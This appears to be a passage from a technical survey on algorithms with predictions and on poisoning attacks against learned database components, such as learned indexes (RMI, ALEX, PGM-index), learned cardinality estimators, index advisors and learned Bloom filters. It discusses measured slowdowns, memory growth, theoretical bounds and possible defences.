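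Anand, Ge and colleagues (2022) explain in *Online Algorithms with Multiple Predictions* that scoring predictors by cost isn't enough either. The cost of a step depends on what the algorithm did before, so an algorithm can follow a predictor's advice and still incur a higher cost than if it had followed that predictor from the start. Suppose there are two states, every task costs 0.01 in either one, and a move costs 1. One predictor always recommends the first state and the other always the second. Following either one throughout costs 0.01 per task. Hedge gives them equal weight, and if it draws a predictor afresh for each task, it moves half the time and incurs an average cost of 0.51 per task. Its regret is still zero when measured by the predictors' own costs, because those are equal.

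### Combinations that bound the cost

*Learning-Augmented Online Minimization with Dual Predictions* gives a different rule for combining predictors that does bound the cost in laminar set cover, where any two sets are either nested or disjoint. In the parking permit problem, for example, a driver needs a permit on rainy days and can buy one for a day, a week or a longer block, with each short block inside a longer one. The rule simulates m algorithms on the real requests, each of which could use a different predictor, and at each request follows the algorithm with the lowest total cost so far. Its own cost is at most m times that of the best algorithm.

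Let W be the algorithm that finishes with the lowest cost. The rule follows another algorithm only while that algorithm's total is no higher than W's. Purchases are permanent and totals never fall, so the rule spends at most W's final cost on purchases copied from any one algorithm, and at most m times that cost across all m algorithms. If two honest predictors lead to costs of 100 and 120 and a corrupted one leads to 5,000, the driver pays at most 300. A corrupted predictor can perform well at first so that the rule follows its algorithm, but corruption can't falsify the algorithm's total, because the rule calculates that from real requests.

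Including an advice-free algorithm with ratio α caps the cost at mα times the optimum even if every predictor is corrupted, but the factor m can cancel all the benefit. In ski rental, a special case of laminar set cover, combining the blind skier with the baseline skier this way guarantees a consistency of 2 and a robustness of 4, which is no better than the baseline alone. The method is more useful when there are several predictors to choose from, or when the best ratio without advice is large.

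The same paper limits the harm when an attacker corrupts only part of one prediction. For each day, the predictor estimates a dual value, which is roughly that day's share of the optimal cost and never more than the price of a one-day permit. On a rainy day without a permit, the driver buys the longest permit whose days have predicted values adding up to at least half its price. If there is none, a standard algorithm with ratio R handles that day. The expected cost is at most

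2 · OPT + 2 · (total overestimate) + 2R · (total underestimate).

If a one-day permit costs 1 and the driver rejects values outside the range from 0 to 1, each corrupted day adds at most 2 to this bound when its value is too high and at most 2R when it is too low.

For metrical task systems in general, always following the algorithm with the lowest cost so far could make the total cost very high, because two algorithms that keep overtaking each other would force a move every time. A theorem by Antoniadis and colleagues, which the same paper uses as a safeguard, still guarantees that m algorithms can be combined at a cost of order m times that of the best one on any input. The earlier example of switching between two caching policies is the case m = 2. The cost of switching stays bounded because all the algorithms start in the same state, so the distance between any two of them is at most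 their combined movement cost. A combination can therefore follow one algorithm until its cost passes a limit, then switch to another and raise the limit.

Anand and colleagues reduce the factor from m to order log m for online covering problems in which the algorithm can buy fractions of a set. At each step, the algorithm receives m suggestions, all of which must satisfy the new request. It then buys more of each set at a rate that depends on the set's price, the fraction already bought and the average of the suggestions. If only one suggestion includes a set, the fraction bought grows slowly at first and then exponentially.

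In the simplest case, each suggestion names a single set. If a suggestion names a set of price s, that set's fraction reaches one half after at most s · ln(1 + m/2) units of time, and the algorithm spends at most 1.5 per unit of time. It then doubles all the fractions to complete the purchase, so its total cost is at most 3 ln(1 + m/2) times the price of the good sets, or about 5.4 times for ten suggestions. Anand and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do better than order log m. A robust version also keeps the cost within a constant factor of the best guarantee without predictions.

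This bound also applies when an attacker corrupts different predictors at different steps. It compares the algorithm's cost with that of the lowest-cost solution that agrees with at least one predictor's suggestion at every step, and that predictor can change between steps. The good suggestions must still fit together, because combining parts of several sensible plans can produce a high-cost solution.

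Parking permits must be bought whole, and the paper on dual predictions gives a way to turn a fractional solution to laminar set cover into whole purchases, raising the expected cost by a factor of at most four. With these constants, the bound of order log m is smaller than the m-fold bound only above about 35 predictors. With fewer predictors, the m-fold rule has the smaller factor, but its benchmark is a single algorithm followed from start to finish. If a different predictor is corrupted each week, every such algorithm may be expensive.

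## Does poisoning a learned index slow its searches?

Most of the losses described so far come from proofs or simulations in which someone supplies a bad forecast. Researchers who study learned indexes have instead poisoned the training data, rebuilt the index and timed it.

A database uses an index to find a record from its key, such as a customer number. The standard kind, the B-tree, divides the sorted keys into blocks, and a search follows pointers from a root block down to the right one. Search time grows with the logarithm of the number of keys and depends very little on how the keys are distributed.

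A learned index, which Kraska and colleagues proposed in 2018, replaces most of the pointers in a conventional index with a model. The model predicts a key's position in the sorted array, and a search around that position finds the exact one. If the keys are evenly spread, a straight line predicts their positions well and takes up almost no memory. For less regular keys, Kraska and colleagues designed the recursive model index (RMI). Its first model estimates where the key lies, and the index uses this estimate to select one of thousands of straight lines, each fitted to a small part of the array.

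Performance here means lookup time and, secondarily, memory use. The baseline without predictions is a B-tree or the closely related B+-tree.

*Mathematical Foundations of Poisoning Attacks on Linear Regression over Cumulative Distribution Functions* (Sato, Aumüller and Matsui, 2026) gives a small example with the keys 2, 11, 13, 19, 32, 36 and 39. The best-fitting line puts key 19 at position 3.6, while its true position is 4. If an attacker inserts the key 12, then 13 and every later key move up by one position. The best-fitting line for all eight keys has a mean squared error (the average squared difference between predicted and true positions) of 0.30, up from 0.13 for the original seven.

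The inserted key really is in the array, so the model still learns from correct positions, but the insertion makes those positions harder to fit with a straight line.

The definition of damage compares two predictions on the same instance, but inserting keys also changes the instance, because it lengthens the array and moves many keys. A comparison of lookup times before and after the attack therefore includes the effect of having more data. Inserting the same number of random keys instead gives an estimate of that effect. Net harm is easier to measure, because a B+-tree built on the poisoned keys holds the same data as the poisoned learned index.

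### Why large errors cost little time

Suppose the predicted position is off by at most 10 places. The local search must cover 21 positions, and binary search, which halves the range at each step, takes about 4.4 steps. If the prediction can be off by up to 1,000 places, searching the 2,001 positions takes about 11 steps. The maximum error is 100 times as large, but the search takes only about 2.5 times as many steps.

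Some indexes use the doubling search from the first section, called exponential search, which dampens errors in the same way. The number of steps also has a cap. In an array of 200 million keys, binary search without any model takes about 28 steps, and exponential search from the worst possible starting point takes about 55. Even a useless prediction therefore only about doubles the number of steps. (The time can rise by more or less than this, because a step that has to fetch data from main memory takes much longer than one that finds it in the processor's cache.)

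The mean squared error can also rise a great deal when most searches haven't changed. Suppose that every prediction in an array of 1,000 keys is off by 10 places, and an attack then makes 10 of them off by 1,000. The mean squared error rises from 100 to about 10,100. With exponential search, finding each of those 10 keys now takes about 20 look-ups instead of 7, but the average number of look-ups over all keys rises by only 2%.

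### The first attack and its missing stopwatch

*The Price of Tailoring the Index to Your Data* (Kornaropoulos, Ren and Tamassia, 2020) is the first study of poisoning attacks on learned indexes. The attacker knows all the legitimate keys and can add up to 20% more before the index is built. Such an attack is plausible when many people contribute data, as when patients volunteer medical records or users report suspicious network activity. The attacker wants to slow searches in general rather than hide a particular record.

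The attack finds the one new key that raises the mean squared error most, inserts it, and repeats until the budget runs out. For a single straight line, the error rose by a factor of up to 100. For a complete RMI it rose by a factor of up to 300, and for one of the lines inside it by up to 3,000. (The abstract gives 3,000 for the complete index too, but the list of contributions gives 300.)

Kornaropoulos and colleagues couldn't measure lookup time because the optimised code behind the original RMI wasn't public, so they estimated that the system might have to access up to 10 times as many memory locations. This agrees with the hundredfold rise in squared error, which makes the typical error 10 times as large. A search that scanned every position between the predicted and true ones would then read 10 times as many, but an exponential search would need only about 7 more look-ups.

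Two later papers report the missing lookup times. In *Mathematical Foundations*, Sato and colleagues timed lookups that used a single line fitted to 1,000 keys, followed by an exponential search. With 20% poison keys, the average lookup took up to 1.6 times as long. Adding the same number of random keys made hardly any difference, so the slowdown came from where the attacker put the keys. In *Poisoning Attacks on the PGM-index* (2026), Sato, Aumüller and Matsui ran the 2020 attack against complete RMIs on arrays of 200 million to 800 million keys. With 10% poison keys, lookup time rose by at most 4%.

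An attack that can multiply an RMI's squared error by hundreds added very little to search time, although the error figures and the times come from different datasets and budgets, so they can't be matched exactly. The single line probably slowed down more because local search takes nearly all of its time, whereas a complete index also spends time on its first model and on fetching data from a very large array.

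### Could the same attack be improved?

The 2020 attack has little effect on search time, but it does well by its own measure, the mean squared error. *Mathematical Foundations* proves that the attack is optimal for a single inserted key. As that key moves through the gap between two neighbouring keys, the error can rise, fall, or fall and then rise, but it never peaks in the middle. The worst position is therefore always next to an existing key, and the attack tries all of those positions.

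Repeatedly inserting the best single key doesn't always produce the largest error. In the array of seven keys, the 2020 attack picks 12 and then 10, which gives a mean squared error of 0.56. The best pair, 37 and 38, gives 0.60. The attack misses this pair because neither key is the best single choice.

Sato and colleagues also computed an upper limit on the squared error that any set of inserted keys could cause. For lines fitted to 1,000 keys, this limit was at most 25% above the squared error from the 2020 attack, and 3% above it on average. A 25% increase in squared error would raise the typical error by only about 12%, which would add a third of a look-up to an exponential search. A better attack on squared error would therefore slow the index barely more than the 2020 attack does.

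Poison keys are hard to filter out. Standard methods for fitting a line to dirty data ignore outliers, but the poison keys lie within the normal range, beside legitimate ones. Counting keys doesn't help much either, because in some of the paper's tests, adding 4% more keys raised the squared error tenfold.

### ALEX, before and after construction

The RMI is built once, so an attacker must act before it is built. ALEX, a later learned index, accepts new keys while it is running. It arranges linear models in a tree and leaves gaps in its arrays for new keys. When part of an array becomes too full, ALEX enlarges it or splits it in two.

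Jue (2026), in *Poisoning Learned Index Structures*, attacked ALEX before the index was built and while it was in use. Jue timed only searches for the original keys, using four datasets (Books, Facebook, Lognormal and Wiki TS) from SOSD, a standard benchmark for learned indexes.

To attack the index before construction, Jue added 5% to 20% poison keys to arrays of up to 100,000 keys, choosing them to raise the mean squared error. Lookups then took 0.855 to 1.029 times as long as before. Because some searches became faster and the slowdown didn't grow steadily with the number of poison keys, Jue attributes most of the variation to measurement noise.

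To test the attack during operation, Jue built ALEX on clean arrays of roughly 100,000 to a million keys, then inserted up to 200,000 more in batches and timed searches for the original keys again after each batch. These searches took up to 2.8 times as long at the peak. Search times rose as keys accumulated and often levelled off well above their starting point, with jumps where ALEX split or retrained part of the tree.

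The attacker needed to know almost nothing about the index. One version of the attack inspected ALEX's internal structure and targeted its most crowded regions. Another drew keys at random from the whole key range and didn't use the measured search times. The informed version did slightly more harm at its peak, but by the end the random version often did as much or more.

In the tests by Sato and colleagues, random keys serve as the control and have almost no effect when added before the index is built, but in a running ALEX they are nearly the strongest attack. The harm seems to come less from a clever choice of keys than from adding many keys where the existing structure has to change. Jue points out that ordinary growth or a data migration could create similar conditions without an attacker.

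The location of the poisoning keys affects the slowdown. On the Lognormal and Wiki TS datasets, the new keys landed among most of the existing ones and disturbed nearly the whole index. On the Facebook dataset, they looked just as widely spread, but nearly all of them fell between a small group of neighbouring keys, and the slowdown was the smallest among the four datasets.

To separate the effect of an attack from that of growth, Jue also inserted real keys from each dataset. Jue shows that these keys follow the original distribution and takes this as confirmation that the slowdown is adversarial, but gives no lookup time for them in the text. The larger array can't explain a slowdown by a factor of 2.8, because a fifth more keys would add only about a quarter of a step to a binary search. But the B-tree comparison covers only the attack before construction, and without a B-tree that received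 the same insertions, the net harm is unknown.

The figure also leaves out the time ALEX spent on insertions, because Jue timed searches separately. The paper doesn't report memory use, which matters for the attack before construction.

### An index that pays in memory

The PGM-index limits the error of every prediction in advance. It covers the sorted keys with as few straight segments as possible while keeping each segment within a chosen distance ε of the true positions. A smaller index of the same kind finds the right segment. With ε = 128, the final search always covers about 257 positions and takes about 8 steps, whatever keys an attacker inserts. The open-source search engine Manticore Search uses the PGM-index.

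An attacker who can't increase the error can still increase the number of segments. Suppose the attacker inserts 257 keys at consecutive integers beside a legitimate key. Positions then rise by 257 over a tiny range of key values. A line steep enough to stay within 128 places of them predicts too high a position for the next legitimate key, unless that key is very close, so the index has to start a new segment.

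Sato and colleagues used this idea to build an attack that works through the array from left to right and decides how much of the budget to use on each segment. With 10% poison keys and ε = 128, the number of segments on YCSB, a dataset with very evenly spread keys, rose from 663 to 79,800, and the index grew by the same factor of 120. With 1% poison keys, the number of segments still rose by a factor of 15.5.

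On the other five real-world datasets, the 10% attack enlarged the index by a factor of 1.46 to 6.73, though it was not much weaker there. It added about 80,000 segments to each of the YCSB, Longitudes and Longlat indexes, which started with 663, 13,700 and 58,100 segments respectively. The factor of 120 for YCSB is therefore mostly due to the small size of its original index. The budget of 20 million keys is enough for about 78,000 runs of 257 keys, so each run adds roughly one segment.

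Lookup time rose by at most 22%, also on YCSB. The attack increased the number of segments from 663 to 79,800, which by a rough count raises the binary search for the right segment from about 9 steps to about 16. Adding the 8 steps of the final search gives 17 steps before the attack and 24 after it, an increase of about 40%. The measured lookup time rose by about half that much, and Sato and colleagues think cache misses in the larger structure caused at least part of the delay.

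Random keys had a much smaller effect, so most of the damage came from the choice of keys rather than the extra data. Adding the same number of random keys doubled the size of the index on YCSB, enlarged it by at most 2% on the other real-world datasets, and raised lookup time by at most 3%.

### Did the attack make the index worse than a B+-tree?

The next table compares the PGM-index with a B+-tree built on the same poisoned keys. Amzn and Osmc have 800 million legitimate keys, and the others have 200 million. The values before the attack are calculated from the published ratios.

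| Dataset | PGM size before (MB) | PGM size after (MB) | B+-tree size after (MB) | PGM time before (µs) | PGM time after (µs) | B+-tree time after (µs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amzn | 4.2 | 10.5 | 62.3 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Osmc | 10.4 | 15.7 | 62.3 | 0.92 | 1.03 | 0.93 |
| Face | 4.0 | 5.9 | 15.6 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| YCSB | 0.01 | 1.2 | 15.6 | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Longitudes | 0.2 | 1.4 | 15.6 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
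| Longlat | 0.9 | 2.2 | 15.6 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.80 |

Even after poisoning, the learned index uses less memory than the B+-tree on every dataset. On YCSB, the index grows by a factor of 120 but is still one-thirteenth the size of the B+-tree.

The attack slows the PGM-index to about the speed of the B+-tree. On YCSB, the PGM-index was 0.15 microseconds faster than the B+-tree before the attack and 0.01 microseconds faster after it. On Amzn, it had a similar lead before the attack and was 0.01 microseconds slower afterward. These 0.01-microsecond differences mean little, since the B+-tree's own times vary by up to 0.03 microseconds between the random and the targeted keys.

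The attack did the clearest net harm on Osmc, where the PGM-index and the B+-tree were about equally fast before the attack and the PGM-index was about 11% slower afterward. On Longitudes, the PGM-index went from slightly faster than the B+-tree to 0.05 microseconds slower. It was also 0.05 microseconds slower on Longlat after the attack, but it was already slower there before, and the attack changed almost nothing.

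### How much worse could it get?

A stronger attack might exist, so Sato and colleagues also calculated upper bounds on the number of segments. The simplest bound holds for any data when ε is at least 1/2. Each inserted key adds at most one segment, because the index can always split the segment where the key lands. On some specially constructed arrays, every inserted key adds one. But for Amzn, with 80 million poison keys, this bound allows more than 80 million segments, which is far too loose to be useful.

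A tighter bound uses the actual keys. It is calculated by letting the attacker insert the same key many times and requiring the index to use slopes fixed in advance. Both changes favor the attacker, so the resulting number of segments is at least as high as the true worst case. For Amzn, the bound is 1.23 million segments, compared with the 670,000 that the attack produced. Across all the datasets and settings tested, the bound was at most 1.92 times the attack's result, so no attack with the same budget could have produced twice as many segments.

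The size of a PGM-index is roughly proportional to its number of segments, so the bound also gives an approximate maximum size for the poisoned index to compare with the B+-tree's. On YCSB, the maximum is 130,000 segments, or about 2 MB. Of the six datasets in the table, Face comes closest to the B+-tree, at about 10.5 MB against 15.6 MB. At this setting of ε, even the best possible 10% attack should therefore leave the PGM-index smaller than the B+-tree on all six. There is no comparable bound for lookup time, although doubling the number of segments adds only about one step to a binary search.

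A larger ε makes the index more compact by letting each segment cover more keys, but it also means an attacker can increase the number of segments by a larger factor. On YCSB, the 10% attack multiplied the number of segments by 11.6 at ε = 16 and by 120 at ε = 128.

The attacker in these tests knows every legitimate key and the value of ε, and needs between 1 and 15 hours to prepare the poison keys at ε = 128. An attacker who guesses ε wrongly does less damage, but the attack still works. When the true value was 128, the worst guess tested still multiplied the number of segments on YCSB by 22.7. On Amzn, the factor fell from 2.50 with the correct value to 1.36 with the worst guess.

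One possible defence is to insert the most harmful keys in advance as dummy entries, but then the index is as large from the start as the attack would have made it. Sato and colleagues suggest allowing larger errors in regions that are hard to fit, or storing suspicious keys separately, but they haven't tested either idea.

### The same keys in other indexes

The keys designed for the PGM-index also harm other learned indexes, but in different ways. An RMI has a fixed number of models, so its size stayed at 0.19 MB, but its predictions got worse and lookup time rose by up to 40%, compared with 4% for the 2020 attack designed for RMIs. Sato and colleagues suggest that the older attack slowed lookups less because it maximises squared error, which a few very bad predictions can dominate without making the average search much longer.

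On YCSB, poisoning increased the size of PGM++, a refinement of the PGM-index, by a factor of 35,770. That ratio is misleading because the index started at about 50 bytes and ended at 1.7 MB. Lookup time rose by 30%.

ALEX can take up much more memory when it is built from poisoned data. As it builds the index, it checks how well a line fits each group of keys and may divide the group further if the fit is poor. The PGM attack made ALEX 98.6 times as large on YCSB and 129 times as large on a synthetic dataset of uniformly distributed keys. Sato and colleagues report that lookups also slowed.

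This doesn't necessarily contradict Jue, who found that poisoning before construction hardly affected ALEX. Jue measured only time, so if ALEX responded to the poison keys by adding more models, the index could have grown while searches stayed fast, and the experiment wouldn't have shown the growth. The attacks also had different objectives, and the arrays differed in size by a factor of at least 2,000. An array of 100,000 keys can fit in a processor's cache, where a few extra steps take very little time, whereas 200 million 8-byte keys take up 1.6 GB.

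*Poisoning Attacks on the PGM-index* also claims that its attack damages ALEX more than two earlier attacks designed for ALEX do. Those attacks were meant to increase a running ALEX's memory use by inserting keys. For the comparison, Sato and colleagues added the keys to the dataset before building the index, so ALEX's structure could be built to fit them. They say this largely explains why the older attacks did so little. Their claim therefore applies to poisoning before construction and doesn't conflict with the 2.8-fold slowdown that Jue caused by inserting keys during operation.

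Neither paper inserts the PGM attack's keys into a running ALEX, so it isn't known whether they would do more harm there than random keys. Jue also didn't rebuild the slowed index from all its keys, old and new. If the slowdown comes from the way ALEX grows, rebuilding should remove much of it, but the rebuilt index might need more memory.

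## What happens when corrupted estimates drive query planning, filters and sketches?

A learned index searches around its predicted position until it finds the right key, so a bad prediction only makes the search longer. A query planner can't correct a bad prediction this way, because it predicts how many rows each step of a query will return and chooses how to run the query before counting any of them.

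The number of rows a query step returns is its cardinality. *ALECE* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2023) explains that a cardinality estimator predicts this number before the query runs, and the query optimiser uses the prediction to choose a good plan. Suppose a query combines tables of orders, customers and parts. The database can match orders with customers first, or orders with parts first. The final answer is the same, but the intermediate result might have 1,000 rows with one join order and 10 million with the other, and the next step has to process all of them. The optimiser can't run every join order to find out, so it relies on estimates.

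Most database engines estimate cardinalities with simple rules and hand-tuned constants, and the errors grow with the complexity of the query (Yi, Abu-el-Haija and colleagues, 2025, *Is it Bigger than a Breadbox*). Learned estimators are more accurate, but Yi and colleagues say the extra work of operating them has kept them out of practical use. *PACE* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), however, lists systems from Microsoft, Amazon and Huawei that already use them.

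### Two plans and a crossing point

Suppose a filter leaves x orders, and the database must find the customer for each. It can look up each customer separately, which takes 10 units of work per order, or use a hash join, which reads the whole customer table once and takes about 100,000 units for any x. The two plans take the same amount of work at x = 10,000, so the optimiser chooses lookups if its estimate of x is below 10,000 and the hash join otherwise.

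The usual measure of error is the q-error, the larger of estimate/truth and truth/estimate. A perfect estimate has a q-error of 1, and an estimate ten times too high or too low has a q-error of 10.

| True rows | Estimated rows | Q-error | Plan chosen | Cost | Lowest possible cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5,000 | 10 | Lookups | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 11,000 | 9,900 | 1.1 | Lookups | 110,000 | 100,000 |
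| 1,000,000 | 9,900 | 101 | Lookups | 10,000,000 | 100,000 |
| 10 | 10,100 | 1,010 | Hash join | 100,000 | 100 |

The tenfold error in the first row has no effect. The 11% error in the second row changes the plan but adds only 10% to the cost, because the plans cost nearly the same close to the crossing point. A tiny error therefore can't cause a large loss here, whereas it lost the brittle trader half the proceeds. To cause a large loss, an attacker has to move the estimate across the crossing point when the true number is far from it.

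In this example the cost is never more than q times the lowest possible cost, where q is the q-error. For longer queries, there is a similar bound that depends on how the costs add up. Suppose that a plan's cost is the sum of the sizes of its intermediate results, and that every estimate has a q-error of at most q. Let P be the chosen plan and P* the best one. Then

cost(P) ≤ q · estimated cost(P) ≤ q · estimated cost(P*) ≤ q² · cost(P*).

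A query optimiser picks the plan with the lowest estimated cost. Some joins compare every row of one input with every row of the other, so their cost is the product of the two input sizes. If both size estimates are off by a factor of q, the cost estimate can be off by q². The optimiser may underestimate the cost of one plan by q² and overestimate the cost of the best plan by q², so the plan it picks can cost up to q⁴ times as much as the best one. Moerkotte, Neumann and Steidl published a bound of q⁴ in 2009.

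The derivation assumes that the cost formula is right when the row counts are right, and that the optimiser considers every plan. The limit on q must also cover the plans the optimiser rejects, since an overestimate can make it reject the best one, so a low average q-error does not guarantee these bounds. The bounds are 4 and 16 times the lowest cost when q = 2, but a million and a trillion times when q = 1,000, which is too loose to be useful.

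### Poisoning an estimator with ordinary queries

PACE attacks estimators that learn from past queries and their row counts. The attacker might be an unhappy employee with read-only access, or a cloud company that rents a competitor's database. The attacker knows the names and structure of the tables, can count the rows that their own queries return, and can ask the database to show its estimates, but can't see the model or its training queries. The attack adds 450 queries, about 5% of the total, to the training data. Their row counts are correct, and the harm comes from the choice of queries.

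Zhang and colleagues measured estimation error on 1,000 test queries and execution time on 20 queries that join several tables. The databases were IMDB (film data), TPC-H (a standard business benchmark) and STATS (data from the Stack Exchange network). The increases in execution time below are calculated from the published times for five neural-network estimators.

| Database | Increase in mean q-error, average | Increase in execution time, range | Increase in execution time, average |
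|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 370-fold | 1.9- to 8.8-fold | 4.9-fold |
| TPC-H | 138-fold | 4.0- to 8.9-fold | 6.9-fold |
| STATS | 89-fold | 7.6- to 11.6-fold | 9.0-fold |

The database with the largest increase in error had the smallest average slowdown, and the one with the smallest increase in error had the largest slowdown. This can happen because once an estimate is wrong enough to make the optimizer switch plans, making it a hundred times worse doesn't change the plan any further.

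The attack's effect depends heavily on which queries are added. For one estimator on IMDB, the 20 queries took 560 seconds before the attack and 2,412 seconds after it, but only 586 seconds when the added queries were random. Adding more than the default 450 queries had little further effect. On IMDB, 225 added queries multiplied that estimator's q-error by 131, 450 by 242 and 1,800 by 266.

Keeping the model type secret doesn't help much. PACE infers it from the model's behaviour and is right 87.5% of the time, and a wrong inference weakened the attack by only about 8% on average. PACE also trains a detector of unusual queries and uses it to make the added queries resemble ordinary ones, so an outlier filter may miss them.

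A simpler model can be a better defence against poisoning, even if it is less accurate on clean data. On IMDB, the attack raised a linear model's 95th-percentile q-error from 249 to 495. For MSCN, a widely used neural estimator, it rose from 31 to about 60,000.

### Poisoning an estimator through the rows

Other estimators learn from the stored data rather than from past queries, so PACE has no effect on them. In *Algorithmic Complexity Attacks on All Learned Cardinality Estimators*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) attack these too, by inserting and deleting rows in one table. The attacker doesn't know which estimator the database uses, but knows the target queries and their full results. The budget for these changes is a fifth of the table's rows, which is 0.8% of all rows in IMDB and about 1.7% in STATS.

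A few rows can matter this much because joins multiply them. Suppose a query about one film returns 1,000 rows, one for each cast member. If the attacker deletes the film's single row from the table of titles, the query returns nothing. Li, Liu and colleagues add 1 to both counts to avoid dividing by zero, so the q-error is 1,001. Duplicating the film's row would only double the count, giving a q-error of about 2.

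The attack depends on the estimator training on the altered database and then planning queries on the unaltered one. If the attacker left the changes in place, an accurate estimator would predict the new counts correctly. A real attacker would therefore have to alter the rows before training and restore them afterwards. Li, Liu and colleagues treat their attacker mainly as a way to find the worst case for an estimator whose training data is out of date, which can happen in any database that changes.

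In one example, a single row arrives after training. The estimator still predicts that no rows match, so the optimiser picks a nested-loop join, which compares every pair of rows, instead of a hash join. The query takes about 92,000 seconds longer, or more than a day.

The next table gives the q-error that 10% of the estimates exceed, and the increase in execution time. LWNN and MSCN learn from queries, and NeuroCard learns from data.

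| Estimator and database | Q-error before | Q-error after | Increase in q-error | Increase in execution time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LWNN, IMDB | 65 | 32,900 | 506-fold | 18.0-fold |
| MSCN, IMDB | 14 | 6,201 | 445-fold | 15.5-fold |
| NeuroCard, IMDB | 3.3 | 2,972 | 897-fold | 6.3-fold |
| LWNN, STATS | 26 | 24,300 | 935-fold | 4.3-fold |
| MSCN, STATS | 99 | 4,630,000 | 46,700-fold | 2.3-fold |

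The increase in error is a poor predictor of the slowdown. MSCN's q-error rose by a factor of 46,700 on STATS and 445 on IMDB, but its queries took 2.3 times as long on STATS and 15.5 times as long on IMDB.

ALECE gave the fastest plans on IMDB before the attack but slowed down the most, by a factor of 20. A version of MSCN designed for robustness slowed down by a factor of 1.6 on STATS and 6.3 on IMDB, compared with 2.3 and 15.5 for the original. The robust version also receives PostgreSQL's ordinary estimates and samples from the current database, so it has some information that the attack hasn't corrupted.

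Execution time doesn't rise steadily with the budget either. Li, Liu and colleagues tested this with an imaginary estimator that knows the exact row counts of the altered database. Execution took about 29,000 seconds with 1.25% of one STATS table altered and about 31,000 with 2.5%. The time then rose to 52,000 seconds at 5% and 143,000 at 10%, but only to 172,000 at 20%. The plan changes that slowed execution most presumably happened between 2.5% and 10%.

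Both studies measure how much the attack slows queries, but neither timing comparison includes the database's ordinary estimator. A tenfold slowdown could therefore leave queries either faster or far slower than they would have been without a learned model. In both studies the attacker optimises against the test queries, so the slowdown for other queries could be smaller.

### Limits that don't depend on a model

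A pessimistic estimator calculates an upper limit on the number of rows instead of a best guess. If 5,000 orders remain and no order contains more than 3 parts, joining them with parts gives at most 15,000 rows. The limit holds without assumptions about how the data is distributed. *Pessimistic Cardinality Estimation* (2024) describes this one-sided guarantee as the main advantage of pessimistic estimators over traditional and learned ones.

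A database could use such a limit to cap a learned estimate. If a poisoned model predicts 2 million rows in this example, the optimiser can safely reduce that to 15,000. The limit can't correct an estimate that is too low, but it can show how far off the estimate could be. If the model predicts 0 rows and the limit is 1 million, the optimiser might avoid a plan that is fast for 0 rows but extremely slow for a million. The table sizes and the maximum number of matches have to be up to date, or the guarantee fails in the same way as the stale estimator's prediction.

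### Index advisors and other shared components

An index advisor decides which columns of a database to index, and a learned advisor bases this choice on past queries. PIPA, a 2024 attack by Zheng and colleagues, first probes the advisor to find which indexes it tends to choose. It then adds queries to the training workload that make the advisor rank the best indexes lower and mediocre ones higher.

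As a result, queries that needed the missing index read far more data than necessary, and the database must update the useless index whenever someone adds a row. The owner can use the optimiser to estimate the benefit of an index before building it, but that estimate relies on the recorded queries and the predicted row counts, and an attacker may have corrupted either.

*Learned Systems Security* (Schuster, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) proposes a general way to find such weaknesses. An auditor identifies each model in the system and the data that reaches it, checks whether an attacker could poison the training data or supply harmful inputs, and works out the effect on other users. The auditor must also check whether the learned version has a weaker worst-case guarantee than the standard one.

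The paper examines eight kinds of system that users share, including query optimisers, indexes, job schedulers and network routing. It judges that learning makes poisoning possible in all eight, and harmful test-time inputs possible in five. Query optimisers and job schedulers aren't among the five, because an attacker can already overload them by submitting work that really does need a lot of computation. Automatic configuration is also excluded, because its settings are unlikely to be less robust than manual ones. These are judgements about designs, and the paper tests only a few of them.

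Outsiders can sometimes interfere without sending any queries. For example, while a database is tuning its own settings, another program on the same machine could use an unusual amount of memory. The database would then choose settings suited to a machine with little spare memory.

One of the systems Schuster and colleagues study is BAO, a learned optimiser that chooses among plans PostgreSQL produces under different settings. BAO learns from measured run times. An attacker who only sends queries can't falsify those times but can choose which queries BAO learns from. Schuster and colleagues say that repeating one query often enough would remove all the benefit of learning. They didn't measure this, since it follows from BAO's design.

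They did attack the memory use of ALEX, the learned index that Jue later slowed by inserting keys. A node in ALEX holds an array of pointers to the nodes below it. When a lower node splits and the array has no spare pointers for it, the array doubles in length. An attacker who keeps inserting keys at the edge of one range can force a doubling with every split, and ten doublings make the array 1,024 times as long. The array has plenty of room elsewhere, but ALEX never rearranges the node to use that room.

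The attacker needs only a rough idea of the range of keys. Starting from 10 million legitimate keys, the attack exhausted 512 GB of memory in 12 to 15 minutes, after 280 to 350 million insertions. The same number of ordinary insertions needed just over 10 GB. On a machine with 16 GB, ALEX crashed within 14 seconds, after 14 million insertions. The attack also made ALEX almost four times slower. Local search corrects a wrong position, but nothing in ALEX limits the memory its splits use.

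Blocking users who cause too many splits might help, but Schuster and colleagues point out that an attacker could slow down or use several accounts. They recommend that learned replacements keep the worst-case limits of the original systems.

### Bloom filters

Databases often check whether a key exists before reading the disk. A Bloom filter does this with a small array of bits. It never rejects a stored key, but it accepts a few absent ones, and each of these false positives causes a needless read. With 10 bits per key, the false-positive rate is about 0.8%.

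The learned Bloom filter, which Kraska and colleagues proposed along with the learned index, puts a classifier in front of a smaller backup Bloom filter. The classifier learns to recognise stored keys, and the backup filter holds every stored key that the classifier rejects. The system accepts a key if either part accepts it, so it never rejects a stored key, even if the classifier is useless.

This guarantee holds only if the filter is used with the same classifier it was built with. If someone alters or retrains the classifier without rebuilding the backup filter, the classifier and the backup filter can both reject a stored key. The database then reports that an existing record is missing, which is worse than a slow answer.

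The false-positive rate has no such protection. Suppose the set has 1 million keys. The classifier recognises half of them and wrongly accepts 0.5% of absent keys, and the backup filter has 5 million bits for the other half. The overall false-positive rate is then about 1.3%. If poisoning stops the classifier from recognising any stored keys, the backup filter must hold all 1 million in the same space, and the rate rises to about 9.7%. That is more than seven times the original rate, but only slightly above the roughly 9.2% of an ordinary Bloom filter with 5 million bits, which also needs no memory for a classifier.

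The opposite failure, in which the classifier accepts too many absent keys, is worse. If poisoning makes it accept 60% of them, the false-positive rate is at least 60%, because the backup filter checks only the keys that the classifier rejects. The owner could detect this by testing the classifier on known absent keys before using it. That test wouldn't stop an attacker who finds a few absent keys that an honest classifier accepts and sends many similar ones, each of which may cause a disk read. In an ordinary filter with secret, random hash functions, finding one false positive doesn't help an attacker find another.

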